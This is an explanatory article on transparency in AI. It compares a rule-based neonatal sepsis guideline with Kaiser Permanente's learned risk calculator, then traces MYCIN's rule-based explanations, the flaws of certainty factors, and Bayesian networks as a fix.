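# Transparency and the use of external data in machine learning

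## What do transparency, symbolic programs and external data mean?

In artificial intelligence, transparency is the degree to which people can find out how a system works, what went into it and why it gave a particular output. In the field's first decades, programs mostly followed rules that people had written and could read. Today's systems mostly learn from large amounts of data from outside the program, and the people who build them often cannot explain the systems' behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much of this loss of transparency is unavoidable, which matters to anyone responsible for what such a system does.

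### One decision, made two ways

Between 0.2 and 2 in every 1000 newborns develop early-onset sepsis, a serious bacterial infection, soon after birth. Doctors cannot safely wait until they are certain, so they give antibiotics to many babies who turn out to have no infection. *Safety and effectiveness of the early-onset sepsis calculator to reduce antibiotic exposure* (Van der Weijden, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ten Dutch hospitals that compared two ways of choosing which babies to treat.

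Five of the hospitals kept a written rule. It lists eight risk factors in the mother and 15 in the baby, and marks each as a red flag or a lesser flag. The rule calls for antibiotics if there is one red flag or two lesser flags, and observation if there is a single lesser flag. The other five hospitals used a calculator from Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care organisation. Staff enter facts about the mother and the birth, such as her highest temperature, and the calculator estimates the probability of infection. Staff then adjust that estimate for how the baby looks.

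Each group had 915 newborns with at least one risk factor. Doctors started antibiotics within a day for 26.6% of newborns in the rule group and 7.2% in the calculator group. Fewer babies in the calculator group met the trial's criteria for harm, such as needing help with breathing (7.0% against 14.6%). The equation may not account for all of these differences, since the calculator hospitals also had to observe babies for at least 24 hours, against 12 under the rule.

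The Dutch rule would be a small *symbolic program* if it were put into software. Such a program reasons with explicit statements, such as if-then rules, usually written by people. The calculator is a *learned model* because its behaviour comes from numbers that researchers fitted to data. Those numbers are its *parameters*, and adjusting them is called *training*.

In this case the whole learned model fits on two lines. For a hospital where 0.5 babies per 1000 develop the infection, Kaiser Permanente's *FAQ for EMR Implementation* gives:

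risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

s = 40.5656 + 0.868 × T − 6.9325 × W + 0.0877 × W² + 1.2256 × (H + 0.05)^0.2 + four further terms

Here T is the mother's highest temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, W is the length of the pregnancy in weeks, and H is the number of hours between her waters breaking and the birth. The other terms cover antibiotics during labour and whether she carries group B streptococcus, the most common cause of these infections. These terms are all zero if she tests negative for streptococcus and receives no antibiotics. For such a mother at 40 weeks, giving birth 12 hours after her waters broke, the risk is 0.7 per 1000 with a temperature of 100.4°F (38°C) and 3.4 per 1000 with 102.2°F (39°C). Only the temperature differs, so it accounts for the whole rise, and a reader can check this by hand.

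Puopolo, Draper, Wi and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Neonatal Early-Onset Infection*, calculated the value 0.868 from data rather than choosing it themselves. They used the records of 350 infected newborns and 1,063 others, out of 608,014 births at 14 hospitals in California and Massachusetts between 1993 and 2007. They fitted the equation to roughly two-thirds of these records and checked it on the rest. They still made some choices, such as which inputs to use, and preferred a measured temperature to a doctor's diagnosis of infection in the womb because it was more objective. They also avoided the kind of cut-offs used in written guidelines, because in their data the risk rose slowly up to about 100.4°F and steeply after that, and a rule with a single threshold puts a mild fever and a dangerous one in the same class.

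Training works similarly in far larger models. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes it for neural networks, which are mathematical functions made of many simple connected units, with a number called a weight on each connection. Researchers supply examples with known answers, and a formula called a loss function measures how far the network's predictions are from those answers. A learning algorithm changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss. The researchers then test the trained network on examples that they kept out of training. The main difference is size. Kaiser's equation has nine parameters, while the leading language and image models have hundreds of billions or trillions, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026).

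So a learned model can be readable. The calculator is an *interpretable model*, which means a person can follow its structure from input to output without a second model to explain it. With an *opaque model*, people cannot follow how it works even when they can see all its code and numbers.

Working systems also mix rules with learning. Kuzniewicz, Puopolo and colleagues (2017), in *A Quantitative, Risk-Based Approach to the Management of Neonatal Early-Onset Sepsis*, describe how Kaiser's Californian hospitals apply written thresholds to the estimated risk, taking a blood culture at 1 per 1000 and giving antibiotics at 3 per 1000. Staff first examine the baby and multiply the odds of infection by 0.41 if it looks well, by 5.0 if the signs are unclear and by 21.2 if it is plainly ill. For the mother with the 39°C fever, the estimate of 3.4 per 1000 drops to about 1.4 if her baby looks well,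 so the baby gets a blood culture but no antibiotics yet. If the signs are unclear, it rises to about 17, and the baby gets antibiotics at once. After the hospitals adopted this scheme, the share of all newborns given antibiotics on their first day fell from 5.0% to 2.6%.

### Two kinds of external data

*External data* is data from outside the program, and it can enter at two different moments.

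Some data enters a system during training. The calculator contains only a handful of numbers fitted to 1,413 patient records, and a doctor who uses it never sees a record. Other data enters while the system runs. Whoever sets up the calculator supplies the local rate of infection. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust's *Kaiser Permanente Sepsis Risk Calculator*, an English hospital guideline, has staff enter 2 per 1000, four times the figure in the worked example above.

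That one entry can change a baby's treatment. *Antibiotic Management for Early-Onset Sepsis in Neonates* describes a study in which seven newborns had infections confirmed by blood culture. With the local rate set at 0.5 per 1000, the calculator recommended antibiotics for two of the seven. With the rate set at 0.8, it recommended them for four, although the babies and what the model had learned about risk factors were the same.

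The distinction matters because it affects how errors are fixed. A hospital can replace a wrong local infection rate in seconds, but if the training data is out of date, the model has to be retrained. Kaiser's original model was fitted to births before 2008. Since then, American hospitals have adopted routine streptococcus screening for all pregnant women and changed how they give antibiotics in labour. *Update to the Neonatal Early-Onset Sepsis Calculator Utilizing a Contemporary Cohort* (2024) therefore presents new coefficients, fitted to 412,595 births from 2010 to 2020, of which only 113 involved the infection.

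Language models take in external data at the same two moments, but on a much larger scale. They learn from text during training, and many can fetch documents from an outside store while they run, which is called *retrieval*. A false statement in an answer may come from the training text or from a retrieved document.

### Three questions about a system

Transparency has three separate parts: how a model computes, what data it was built from, and why it gave a particular output. The calculator does well on all three because its equation is public, its makers have described the births used to build it, and anyone can trace a high estimate to a fever or an early birth.

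Larger systems can be transparent in one respect and opaque in another. The engineers behind a language model know exactly which multiplications and additions it performs, since they wrote the code for them, but may have no idea why it gave a particular answer. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) sets out the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between inference-opacity, which concerns why a network gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opacity, which concerns why its parameters took the values they did given the training data. A complete list of the training data would not remove training-opacity. Stein and Raidl similarly describe learning opacity, the lack of understanding of how the weights change during training. Designers have full access to that process but do not fully understand it, partly because small differences in the starting weights can grow into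 large differences later.

In an influential 2016 analysis, Jenna Burrell named three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or state does not disclose how its system works. The second is a lack of technical knowledge, since most people cannot read code or equations. The third is the scale and character of machine learning. Publication deals with secrecy, and teaching or expert help can deal with missing knowledge, but neither makes a very large learned model readable.

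The calculator has little of any of these. Kaiser Permanente's *General FAQ* describes it as open source, a clinician with some statistics can follow the equation, and its nine parameters are few enough to inspect one by one. A reader could not follow a large neural network even if everything about it were published. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) refines Burrell's scheme by noting that people who are competent to understand a machine in principle may fail in practice because it has too many connections and weights to examine. On this view, opacity depends on both the reader and the system, but past a certain size no reader can understand the system. *Brokerage in the Black Box* treats opacity as intrinsic to the mathematics of these models, so that even full access to the weights may not reveal what caused a specific output. According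 to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, even developers often find it hard to predict how general-purpose models acquire new capabilities and why they behave in certain ways.

### What oversight requires

*Human oversight* is the ability of responsible people to notice, understand, correct or stop what a system does. The history of the newborn calculator has an example of each.

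Kuzniewicz and colleagues reviewed all 12 infected babies born in the first 18 months after the calculator came into full use. Five had looked well at birth, and staff found their infections by continuing to watch them and testing them when symptoms appeared. One of the five had an estimated risk of 0.15 per 1000. Putting that baby's details back through the equation shows which terms kept the estimate low. The equation has been corrected at least twice. Kaiser Permanente fixed a misprint in the original paper, where one term had a minus sign instead of a plus, and researchers refitted the model in 2024. Doctors can also overrule the treatment advice, as they did in the Dutch trial for 49 newborns in the calculator group and 114 in the group under the written rule. In most of these cases, van der Weijden and colleagues could not establish why.

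A nurse can see that a baby is breathing too fast, and a doctor can decide against the advice, without knowing the equation. Working out why an estimate was too low, or fixing the model that produced it, is much harder without that knowledge. A loss of transparency may therefore weaken some parts of oversight much more than others.

### The claim and its history

The change from written rules to learned models took decades. In 1955 and 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved mathematical theorems by manipulating symbols. Expert systems followed in the 1970s and 1980s, storing specialists' knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules. The best known is MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections. Collecting such knowledge by hand was slow, and the programs worked poorly outside their narrow fields, so researchers turned increasingly to probability and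 to learning from data. Neural networks had existed since the field's early days, but they began to outperform other methods only around 2012, when large datasets and graphics processors made much bigger networks practical. The language models of the 2020s developed from these networks.

Many people in the field conclude from this history that newer methods are less transparent than the ones they replaced, and that this loss is necessary for what the newer methods can do. Luke Muehlhauser made both points in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He wrote that logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical ones, yet "many of AI's most useful methods are among its least transparent". He repeated this summary in *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future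 AI Systems* (2014). The concern dates back at least to 1977, when Margaret Boden asked, in a passage that MIRI quotes, how people might write programs that keep control in human hands. Part of her answer was that programs should be intelligible and explicit.

Muehlhauser presented this as a common view but had doubts about it. A logical program with 200 rules may be easier to read than a statistical model with 200 parts, but he was unsure whether this would still be true with 100,000 of each. He also asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the method and how much from the quality of the interface people use to inspect it.

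Hospital software offers some support for the first part. One of the most widely used American models for detecting sepsis, made by the records company Epic, began as a regression with fixed coefficients, similar to Kaiser's equation. Independent evaluations found that it performed poorly. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic released a second version in 2022 that combines many decision trees, each a branching series of tests on the patient's data. A person can easily read one small tree, but following a large set of them at once is harder.

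The second part, about lost accuracy, is more doubtful. *Predicting risk of early-onset sepsis in low-resource neonatal units*, a study of 18,345 newborns in Harare, measured how well models distinguished infected babies from the others, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. A model built from many decision trees scored 0.712 and an ordinary regression scored 0.687, a difference well within the study's margin of error. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that such differences are often small. It also points out that the organisation deploying a system chooses the algorithm, and therefore how opaque it is, and may find opacity convenient when it doesn't want to answer for its decisions.

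## How did rule-based programs explain themselves, and what could they not explain?

MYCIN is a good test of the belief that older programs were easier to understand, because its developers also recorded where its explanations failed. Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues developed it at Stanford University in the 1970s. It advised doctors on bacteria in the blood and later on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to treat these infections before a laboratory has identified the cause, so MYCIN worked out which organisms were likely and recommended antibiotics effective against them. It eventually held about 450 rules and some 1,000 facts in tables.

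### From a goal to a question

Rule 009 is typical. If an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test) and round, there is evidence that it is *Neisseria*, with a certainty factor of 0.8. A certainty factor measures how much the evidence changes belief in the conclusion.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as the identity of the organism. It collected the rules that could reach a conclusion about that goal and checked each rule's conditions in turn. If a condition depended on a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal with its own rules. When the rules could not supply the fact, the program prompted the doctor for it. Programmers call this backward chaining. It makes explanation much easier because each question can be traced to the rule that needed the answer and the goal that rule was meant to reach.

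As it ran, the program built a record called the history tree. The entry for each goal showed that the doctor had supplied the answer or listed the rules the program had tried, including which had succeeded and why the others had failed. If checking a rule created a new goal, the program placed that goal's entry under the rule.

The explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the project's book, Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings the researchers realised that the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a doctor. The translation was easy because the rules were all combinations of 60 basic functions. Programmers wrote an English template for each function, and the computer filled in the blanks, so the code `SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG`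 came out as "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg". A new rule made from the same functions needed no new explanatory text. Randall Davis, another member of the group, then turned the command into WHY and added a second one, HOW, so that a doctor could move up and down the history tree.

### One consultation, line by line

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation in which the doctor has answered 14 questions. The 15th question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY.

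The reply first restates the question in full to show the doctor which of several meanings of "why" the program has used. It then states the goal, to determine the category of the organism, and lists three established facts: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. The program has yet to establish whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If not, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria, and weak evidence, of strength 0.1, that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The reply ends with the rule's number, 037.

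The doctor types WHY again, and the program moves up a level. It needs the category to find the organism's identity, and it displays Rule 003, which connects the two. The rule compares the organism with the known members of the category and gives evidence of strength 0.9 for those that share certain properties with it.

Next the doctor goes down the tree by typing HOW and the number of the third fact. The program shows why it treated the organism as facultative. Rule 027 had given 0.8 to that conclusion and 0.2 to the conclusion that the organism cannot grow in oxygen, so the program took the stronger one. The doctor then asks HOW about the dye test, and the program replies "You said so" and refers to question 11. The chain ends at something the doctor typed, so a doctor who had misread the laboratory report could find the mistake there.

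These replies are faithful explanations, meaning that they name what produced the output. MYCIN took the text from the stored rule it was running and the facts it had used from the history tree. It had no second model to compose a plausible story about the result. Editing Rule 037 therefore changed both the program's behaviour and its explanation. The reasoning trace of a modern language model, which is the text it writes while working towards an answer, is not guaranteed to be faithful.

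Doctors could also ask questions in simple English after the consultation. In one example, a doctor asks why the program ruled out streptococcus. The program answers that only Rule 033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that rule requires a round organism, but this one is a rod. In another, the doctor asks how the program used the organism's response to oxygen. The reply lists three rules that used the fact, five that failed because of it, and nine more that would have used it but failed in this case. This list let a doctor who doubted the fact see how much depended on it.

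The explanation code could process the rules but not the interpreter, the part of the program that chose and applied them. Programmers therefore wrote a separate routine for each type of question and built their own knowledge of the interpreter into it. If someone later changed the interpreter but forgot to update one of these routines, its explanations could become wrong. Each reply also covered very little. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, describe the replies as accurate for a portion of the reasoning, and point out that a user who wanted a full explanation had to ask for every rule involved.

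### How good was the advice?

None of this would matter much if the advice had been poor. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes the group's first two evaluations, in each of which experts approved of about 75% of the advice. These scores were hard to interpret because nobody knew what a good human specialist would score, and the experts may have been stricter because they knew they were judging a computer.

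The third evaluation dealt with both problems. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used ten difficult cases of meningitis, chosen by a doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods. Each case had ten prescriptions, including one from MYCIN and the treatment the patient had received. The other eight came from five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student, who all worked from the same written summary that the researchers used to run MYCIN. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer had taken part.

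The outside specialists found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65%. The five Stanford specialists' prescriptions averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student's scored 30%. In all ten cases, MYCIN's drugs would also have worked against the organism that was eventually found. Only three of the five Stanford specialists chose drugs that would have worked in every case.

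Ten cases is a small sample, and MYCIN beat the best of the specialists by just two ratings out of 80. The result suggests it was about as good as they were on this task, but doesn't establish that it was better. Still, a program made of readable rules had reached specialist level in a difficult part of medicine. The study did not include a statistical model, so we can't conclude from it whether a less readable program would have done even better. The study also tested only the prescriptions. The outside specialists never saw an explanation, so there was no test of whether WHY and HOW helped anyone catch a mistake.

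Doctors said they wanted explanations. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) surveyed 146 physicians. Eighty-five had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors who had not signed up, and 41% of those contacted in this group responded. The survey listed 15 things an advice program might be expected to do, and the physicians marked how much they agreed with each, on a scale scored from −2 to +2.

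Physicians rated a program's ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42, followed by being portable and flexible, at 1.14. The statements that a program should never make a wrong diagnosis and never make an error in planning treatment scored −0.45 and −0.25. Both statements required perfection, so physicians who don't expect a colleague to be right every time could reject them and still care a great deal about accuracy. The scores therefore don't establish that physicians preferred explanation to accuracy. More than half of the sample had also chosen to attend a computing course, and most had never used the programs they were giving opinions about.

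### What the rules left out

The clearest evidence of what MYCIN could not explain came from an attempt to teach with it. William Clancey, who had worked on the explanation system, built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules to instruct medical students. The researchers expected teaching from the rules to be fairly simple, because they assumed the rules contained what experts knew and the program could already display them in English.

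For example, one short rule tells the program not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under 8. Clancey explains why in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. The drug binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth, this permanently blackens the teeth, and people do not want black teeth. None of that is in the rule. A student who asked WHY would see the rule and then the goal above it, and could keep asking up to the top of the tree without learning that the drug damages teeth.

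This gap matters in practice because, as Clancey points out, a doctor who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it. If an infection may kill the child and tetracycline could stop it, the drug is worth using even though it discolours teeth. A doctor who knows only the rule cannot make that judgment.

Clancey found that the experts mostly did not think through the steps missing from their rules. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or gave reasons only slowly and tentatively. They had stopped needing the intermediate steps because these were the same in every case. So the rules could be a fair record of how experts decide and still leave out why the decisions are right. Adding the missing steps does not fully solve the problem. Each step has further steps beneath it, down to the chemistry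 of how the drug binds, and how many to include depends on who is asking.

The order of MYCIN's questions was a different problem, because there was mostly no plan behind it. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. In one consultation, it asked in turn about surgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, infection in hospital and burns. A student who watched a senior doctor ask these questions would assume that the order followed a plan, but MYCIN asked about alcohol before steroids because the rule on alcohol was number 535 and the rule on steroids was number 543.

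Within a single rule, however, the order of the conditions often did matter. The alcohol rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism, so the doctor isn't asked about a child's drinking. This order was deliberate, but both look like ordinary medical conditions in the printed rule, so a reader could not tell a deliberate sequence from an accidental one.

### Strategy, structure and support

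Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds and illustrated them with the steroid rule. The rule applies when a patient with bacterial meningitis takes corticosteroids and only circumstantial evidence is available. It then gives evidence for three organisms, most strongly for *E. coli*, at 0.4.

*Support* is the reason the rule is true. Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can infect the patient. *Structure* is how the facts and diagnoses fit into larger classes. Taking steroids is one of several conditions that weaken a patient's defences, and the three organisms are among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. *Strategy* is the plan for what to look at and when. A doctor who has settled on bacterial meningitis might next look for anything that widens the range of possible causes, and would ask about weakened defences in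 general before steroids.

MYCIN's explanations contained little of the knowledge behind its rules, although some of it was implicit in the order of conditions and in how some rules triggered others. The group recovered part of it. Clancey describes a program that restated 40 meningitis rules as steps in an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and produces symptoms. The program explained the rule linking alcoholism to pneumococcal meningitis in terms a student can remember and apply elsewhere: alcoholics may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carries organisms into the lungs, and their resistance to infection is low.

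Clancey and a colleague also rebuilt MYCIN's rules as NEOMYCIN, a system that kept the strategy separate from the medical facts. This took many hours of discussion with the original authors, because nobody else could say what some of the conditions were for. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) reports more generally that people who had not written the rules found them hard to change. MYCIN had 450 rules, far fewer than the 100,000 at which Muehlhauser wondered whether a logical program would still be readable.

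The researchers came to much the same view of their own work. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the project's book, they explain why they never published the rules for doctors and students to use: "They are not readable as text, nor were they intended to be."

### The cost of writing everything down

MYCIN never went into use on hospital wards, and the group stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978. The reasons were mostly practical and had little to do with the quality of its advice or explanations. Doctors had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions in each consultation, and they could not volunteer a fact they knew was important. The computers that could run the program were too expensive for most hospitals. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the researchers admit they were naive to think that need and good performance would be enough. Physicians in the survey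 had put explanation first, and MYCIN offered it, but that alone did not make the program practical.

A larger problem with expert systems in general was that people had to supply every rule. An expert had to put into words what they usually did without thinking, and a specialist programmer, known as a knowledge engineer, had to turn this into rules. The two then repeatedly ran cases through the program, looked for mistakes and revised the rules. The MYCIN group called this process the critical bottleneck in building expert systems.

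The group built tools to let experts enter rules directly, but these did not remove the need for knowledge engineers, and experts seemed to have less time to give as the subject became more complex. The group also considered having a program read medical journals, but concluded that preparing the articles would take as much thought as writing the rules. It lacked the resources to try learning rules from data. When experts used different concepts for the same problem, no tool could reconcile them, so the group put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

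That was for a few hundred rules on two kinds of infection. XCON, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1980 to configure customers' computer orders, grew to several thousand. Digital's products changed constantly, so its staff had to keep rewriting the rules, and as the rule base grew it became harder to predict what a change would do. The company eventually began rebuilding XCON in a more structured rule language to make it easier to maintain. Each rule was still readable on its own, but reading it did little to show how it would interact with thousands of others.

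Learned models such as the newborn calculator require much less of this labour, because researchers with enough records can fit them, and refit them when conditions change, without interviewing experts about every rule.

### What a doctor could check

Learning from data also removes the author who could defend a rule. MYCIN's files recorded who wrote each rule and when, along with a justification and references to the medical literature. The program could only print these notes, not reason with them, but a doctor who disagreed with a rule could find out who had written it and argue with that person. The newborn calculator's figure of 0.868 for temperature came from a dataset rather than from a person who chose it.

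MYCIN's rules were therefore well suited to checking a single piece of advice. A doctor could find the rule responsible, see which facts it had used and correct a wrong entry. How useful this was depended heavily on what the doctor already knew, since a specialist could supply the reason for the tetracycline rule from memory and a student could not. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He had come to think the label should have referred to the team's representations of what three particular doctors knew. He also agreed that whether a program is a "glass box" depends on how its design fits the practices of the people who use it, and not on the program alone.

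Even a specialist could be misled when circumstances changed. Clancey recalls an outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area of meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus from the San Joaquin Valley. Patients normally had to travel to the valley to catch it, but unusual winds had carried the fungus to the coast. Doctors who understood how the disease spreads could work out what had happened. A rule that looked for recent travel to the valley would have produced the same clear and faithful explanation as in any other year, while pointing doctors away from the right diagnosis.

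## What does handling uncertainty do to transparency?

Nearly nine in ten of MYCIN's rules carried a certainty factor, because the doctors who supplied them were often uncertain. They said an observation "suggests" or "lends credence to" a diagnosis, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the project's book. The researchers considered ordinary probability, but they also wanted each piece of knowledge in its own rule, which an expert could read and change separately. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another chapter, describes certainty factors as an attempt to have both.

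### The arithmetic of certainty factors

Certainty factors run from −1 to 1 and, as measures of a change in belief, are not themselves probabilities. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combined them like this:

x + y(1 − x)

Factors of 0.4 and 0.2 combine to give 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.6 between current belief and certainty, and the second closes a fifth of that gap. The order of the rules doesn't change the result.

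When one rule's conclusion was a condition of another rule, MYCIN multiplied their certainty factors. If a rule had several conditions, MYCIN used the lowest factor among them. David Heckerman gives an example in his encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model*. A grimace suggests chest pain (0.7), a hand at the throat suggests shortness of breath (0.9), and the two symptoms together suggest a heart attack (0.9). The lower of the two symptoms' factors is 0.7, so the result for a heart attack is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

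A doctor could repeat any of these steps by hand, but the numbers were harder to interpret. MYCIN's rules gave extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* in burned patients, because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The certainty factor therefore combined how likely the infection was with how dangerous it would be to miss, and a reader could not separate the two.

MYCIN's published definition expressed certainty factors in terms of probabilities, but Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986) showed that this definition made belief depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.4, one finding supports it with a certainty factor of 0.7, and another counts against it with a factor of −0.5. Under the definition, the final probability is 0.41 if the supporting finding comes first and 0.76 if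 it comes second. MYCIN's formula for combining factors gave the same answer in either order, so the program was not following the definition.

The formula for combining evidence could also change a diagnosis. In MYCIN's original version, eight or nine supporting rules might raise a hypothesis to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of strength 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so one opposing rule could cancel any amount of support. In about 1977 Bill van Melle, a member of the group, changed how the formula handled conflicting evidence, and the same rules then gave about 0.99. Because the rules themselves had not changed, someone reading them would not have seen the difference.

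### Why an uncertain rule cannot stand alone

Heckerman and Horvitz (1986) argued in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* that a better formula would not have solved the main problem. Researchers valued rules because they were modular, meaning that one could be added or deleted without changing the rest. Heckerman and Horvitz pointed out that the word covered two properties. A set of rules is syntactically modular if the program still runs after such a change without anyone rewriting the other rules. It is semantically modular if the other rules also remain correct.

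Rules that are certain normally have both properties. If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, however someone learned that they are parallel and whatever else that person knows. A reader can check such a rule without looking at any other. An uncertain rule can still be syntactically modular, but how strongly it supports its conclusion usually depends on what else is known.

Heckerman and Horvitz showed this with three urns. One contains equal numbers of white and black balls, one contains only white balls, and one contains only black balls. A person is equally likely to have any of the three urns, and draws balls from it one at a time, putting each back before the next draw.

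Suppose the first ball is black. This rules out the all-white urn, but a black ball is also twice as likely to come from the all-black urn as from the mixed one. The probability that the urn is mixed is now

(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

which is exactly what it was before the draw. Now suppose instead that the first ball is white and the second is black. The white ball also leaves the mixed urn at 1/3, but it rules out the all-black urn. The black ball then rules out the all-white urn, so the urn must be mixed.

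The rule "if the ball is black, the urn is mixed" should have a certainty factor of 0 if no other ball has been drawn and 1 if a white ball has already been drawn, so no single number is right for both cases. Because a white ball alone should also have a factor of 0, MYCIN's formula would combine the two draws into 0 + 0 × (1 − 0) = 0, although together they prove that the urn is mixed.

With only two urns, a fixed factor works if each ball goes back before the next draw, because evidence against one urn is evidence for the other. Adding the third urn breaks this, because "not the mixed urn" then covers two very different possibilities, and every draw changes the balance between them. MYCIN had the same problem with the 120 organisms on its list.

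Evidence can also interact when one event has several possible causes. In an example Heckerman uses, a neighbour who likes practical jokes phones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing, and a more reliable neighbour reports the same. The rules for these two reports, with factors of 0.5 and 0.9, combine to give 0.95 for the alarm. A rule from the alarm to a burglary, with a factor of 0.99, gives 0.94 for a burglary. Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm, and the radio reports one.

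News of the earthquake makes it more likely that the alarm really rang, but less likely that there was a burglary, because the earthquake explains the alarm. The rule instead turns any extra belief in the alarm into extra belief in a burglary. A programmer could add a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries, but that rule would lower the estimated chance of a burglary even on a day when nobody had phoned. To be accurate, the program would need a rule for each of the eight combinations of the two calls and the newscast, and each further observation would double the number of rules.

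Repeated evidence causes a similar error. If radio, television and a newspaper all report thousands of deaths from a nuclear accident, a reader should be much less convinced after learning that all three relied on one source. Certainty factors treat the reports as three separate pieces of evidence even when they share a source.

The MYCIN group had noticed the difficulty ten years earlier. In February 1976, Victor Yu was writing meningitis rules with small factors, such as 0.05 and 0.1, that were meant to add up. In a message that *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reproduces, Clancey objected that he did not expect anyone could weigh a fact independently of its whole context. A doctor who saw some of these clues together, he wrote, might not add them up, and might ask why the patient had been given steroids. Yu replied that he believed his conditions were independent. He had also resisted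 merging them into larger rules, because covering all the combinations would take far more rules.

According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, rule writers sometimes chose a factor by looking at other rules with the same conclusion, or with the cut-off of 0.2 in mind. Two rules for streptococcus with factors of 0.1 each combine to 0.19, just below the cut-off. A rule's factor could therefore depend on rules that a doctor never saw. MYCIN's reply to WHY accurately showed the rule and its factor, but the doctor couldn't tell from it whether the factor was right for the patient.

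Horvitz and Heckerman, in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that the assumption was attractive because treating each piece of evidence as separate makes knowledge easier to collect, maintain and explain. This tempts people to do it even where it is wrong. Uncertain rules seemed clearer partly because they left out interactions between pieces of evidence.

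In MYCIN's case, this seems to have done little harm. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every certainty factor to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the recommended drugs stayed the same in all ten cases. With only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the drugs changed in only three. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, most conclusions came from a single rule, and one drug often works against many organisms. The researchers accepted that the method would be less dependable for a program that had to name the most likely diagnosis.

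### Drawing the dependencies

Heckerman and Horvitz proposed making the interactions visible with influence diagrams, which are closely related to Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network has a node for each variable and arrows showing which variables directly affect which others. Each node also has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

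In the network for Mr Holmes, burglary and earthquake both point to the alarm. The alarm points to the phone calls, and the earthquake points to the newscast. The alarm's table covers four situations: a burglary, an earthquake, both, or neither.

Suppose a burglary and an earthquake each have a 1% chance of happening on a given day, independently, and the alarm rings only when at least one happens, and always then. The chance that it rings is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. Once it rings, the probability of a burglary rises from 1% to 1/1.99, or about 50%. If the radio then confirms an earthquake, the probability of a burglary falls back to 1%. The network needs no special rule for this effect, which researchers call explaining away.

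The absence of an arrow from burglary to phone call also represents an assumption, that a burglary affects the call only by setting off the alarm. As Heckerman and Horvitz remark, this would be wrong if Holmes thought his neighbour might be the thief. A reader can find this assumption in the diagram and dispute it, whereas in a set of MYCIN's rules a similar assumption was built into the formula.

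Networks also restore a weaker kind of modularity. Suppose Holmes remembers that it is April Fools' Day and that he played a trick on his neighbour last year. He adds a node for the date, with an arrow to the phone call, and has to revise only the table for the call. In general, someone who adds or removes a variable must reconsider the arrows, then revise only the tables of nodes whose incoming arrows have changed.

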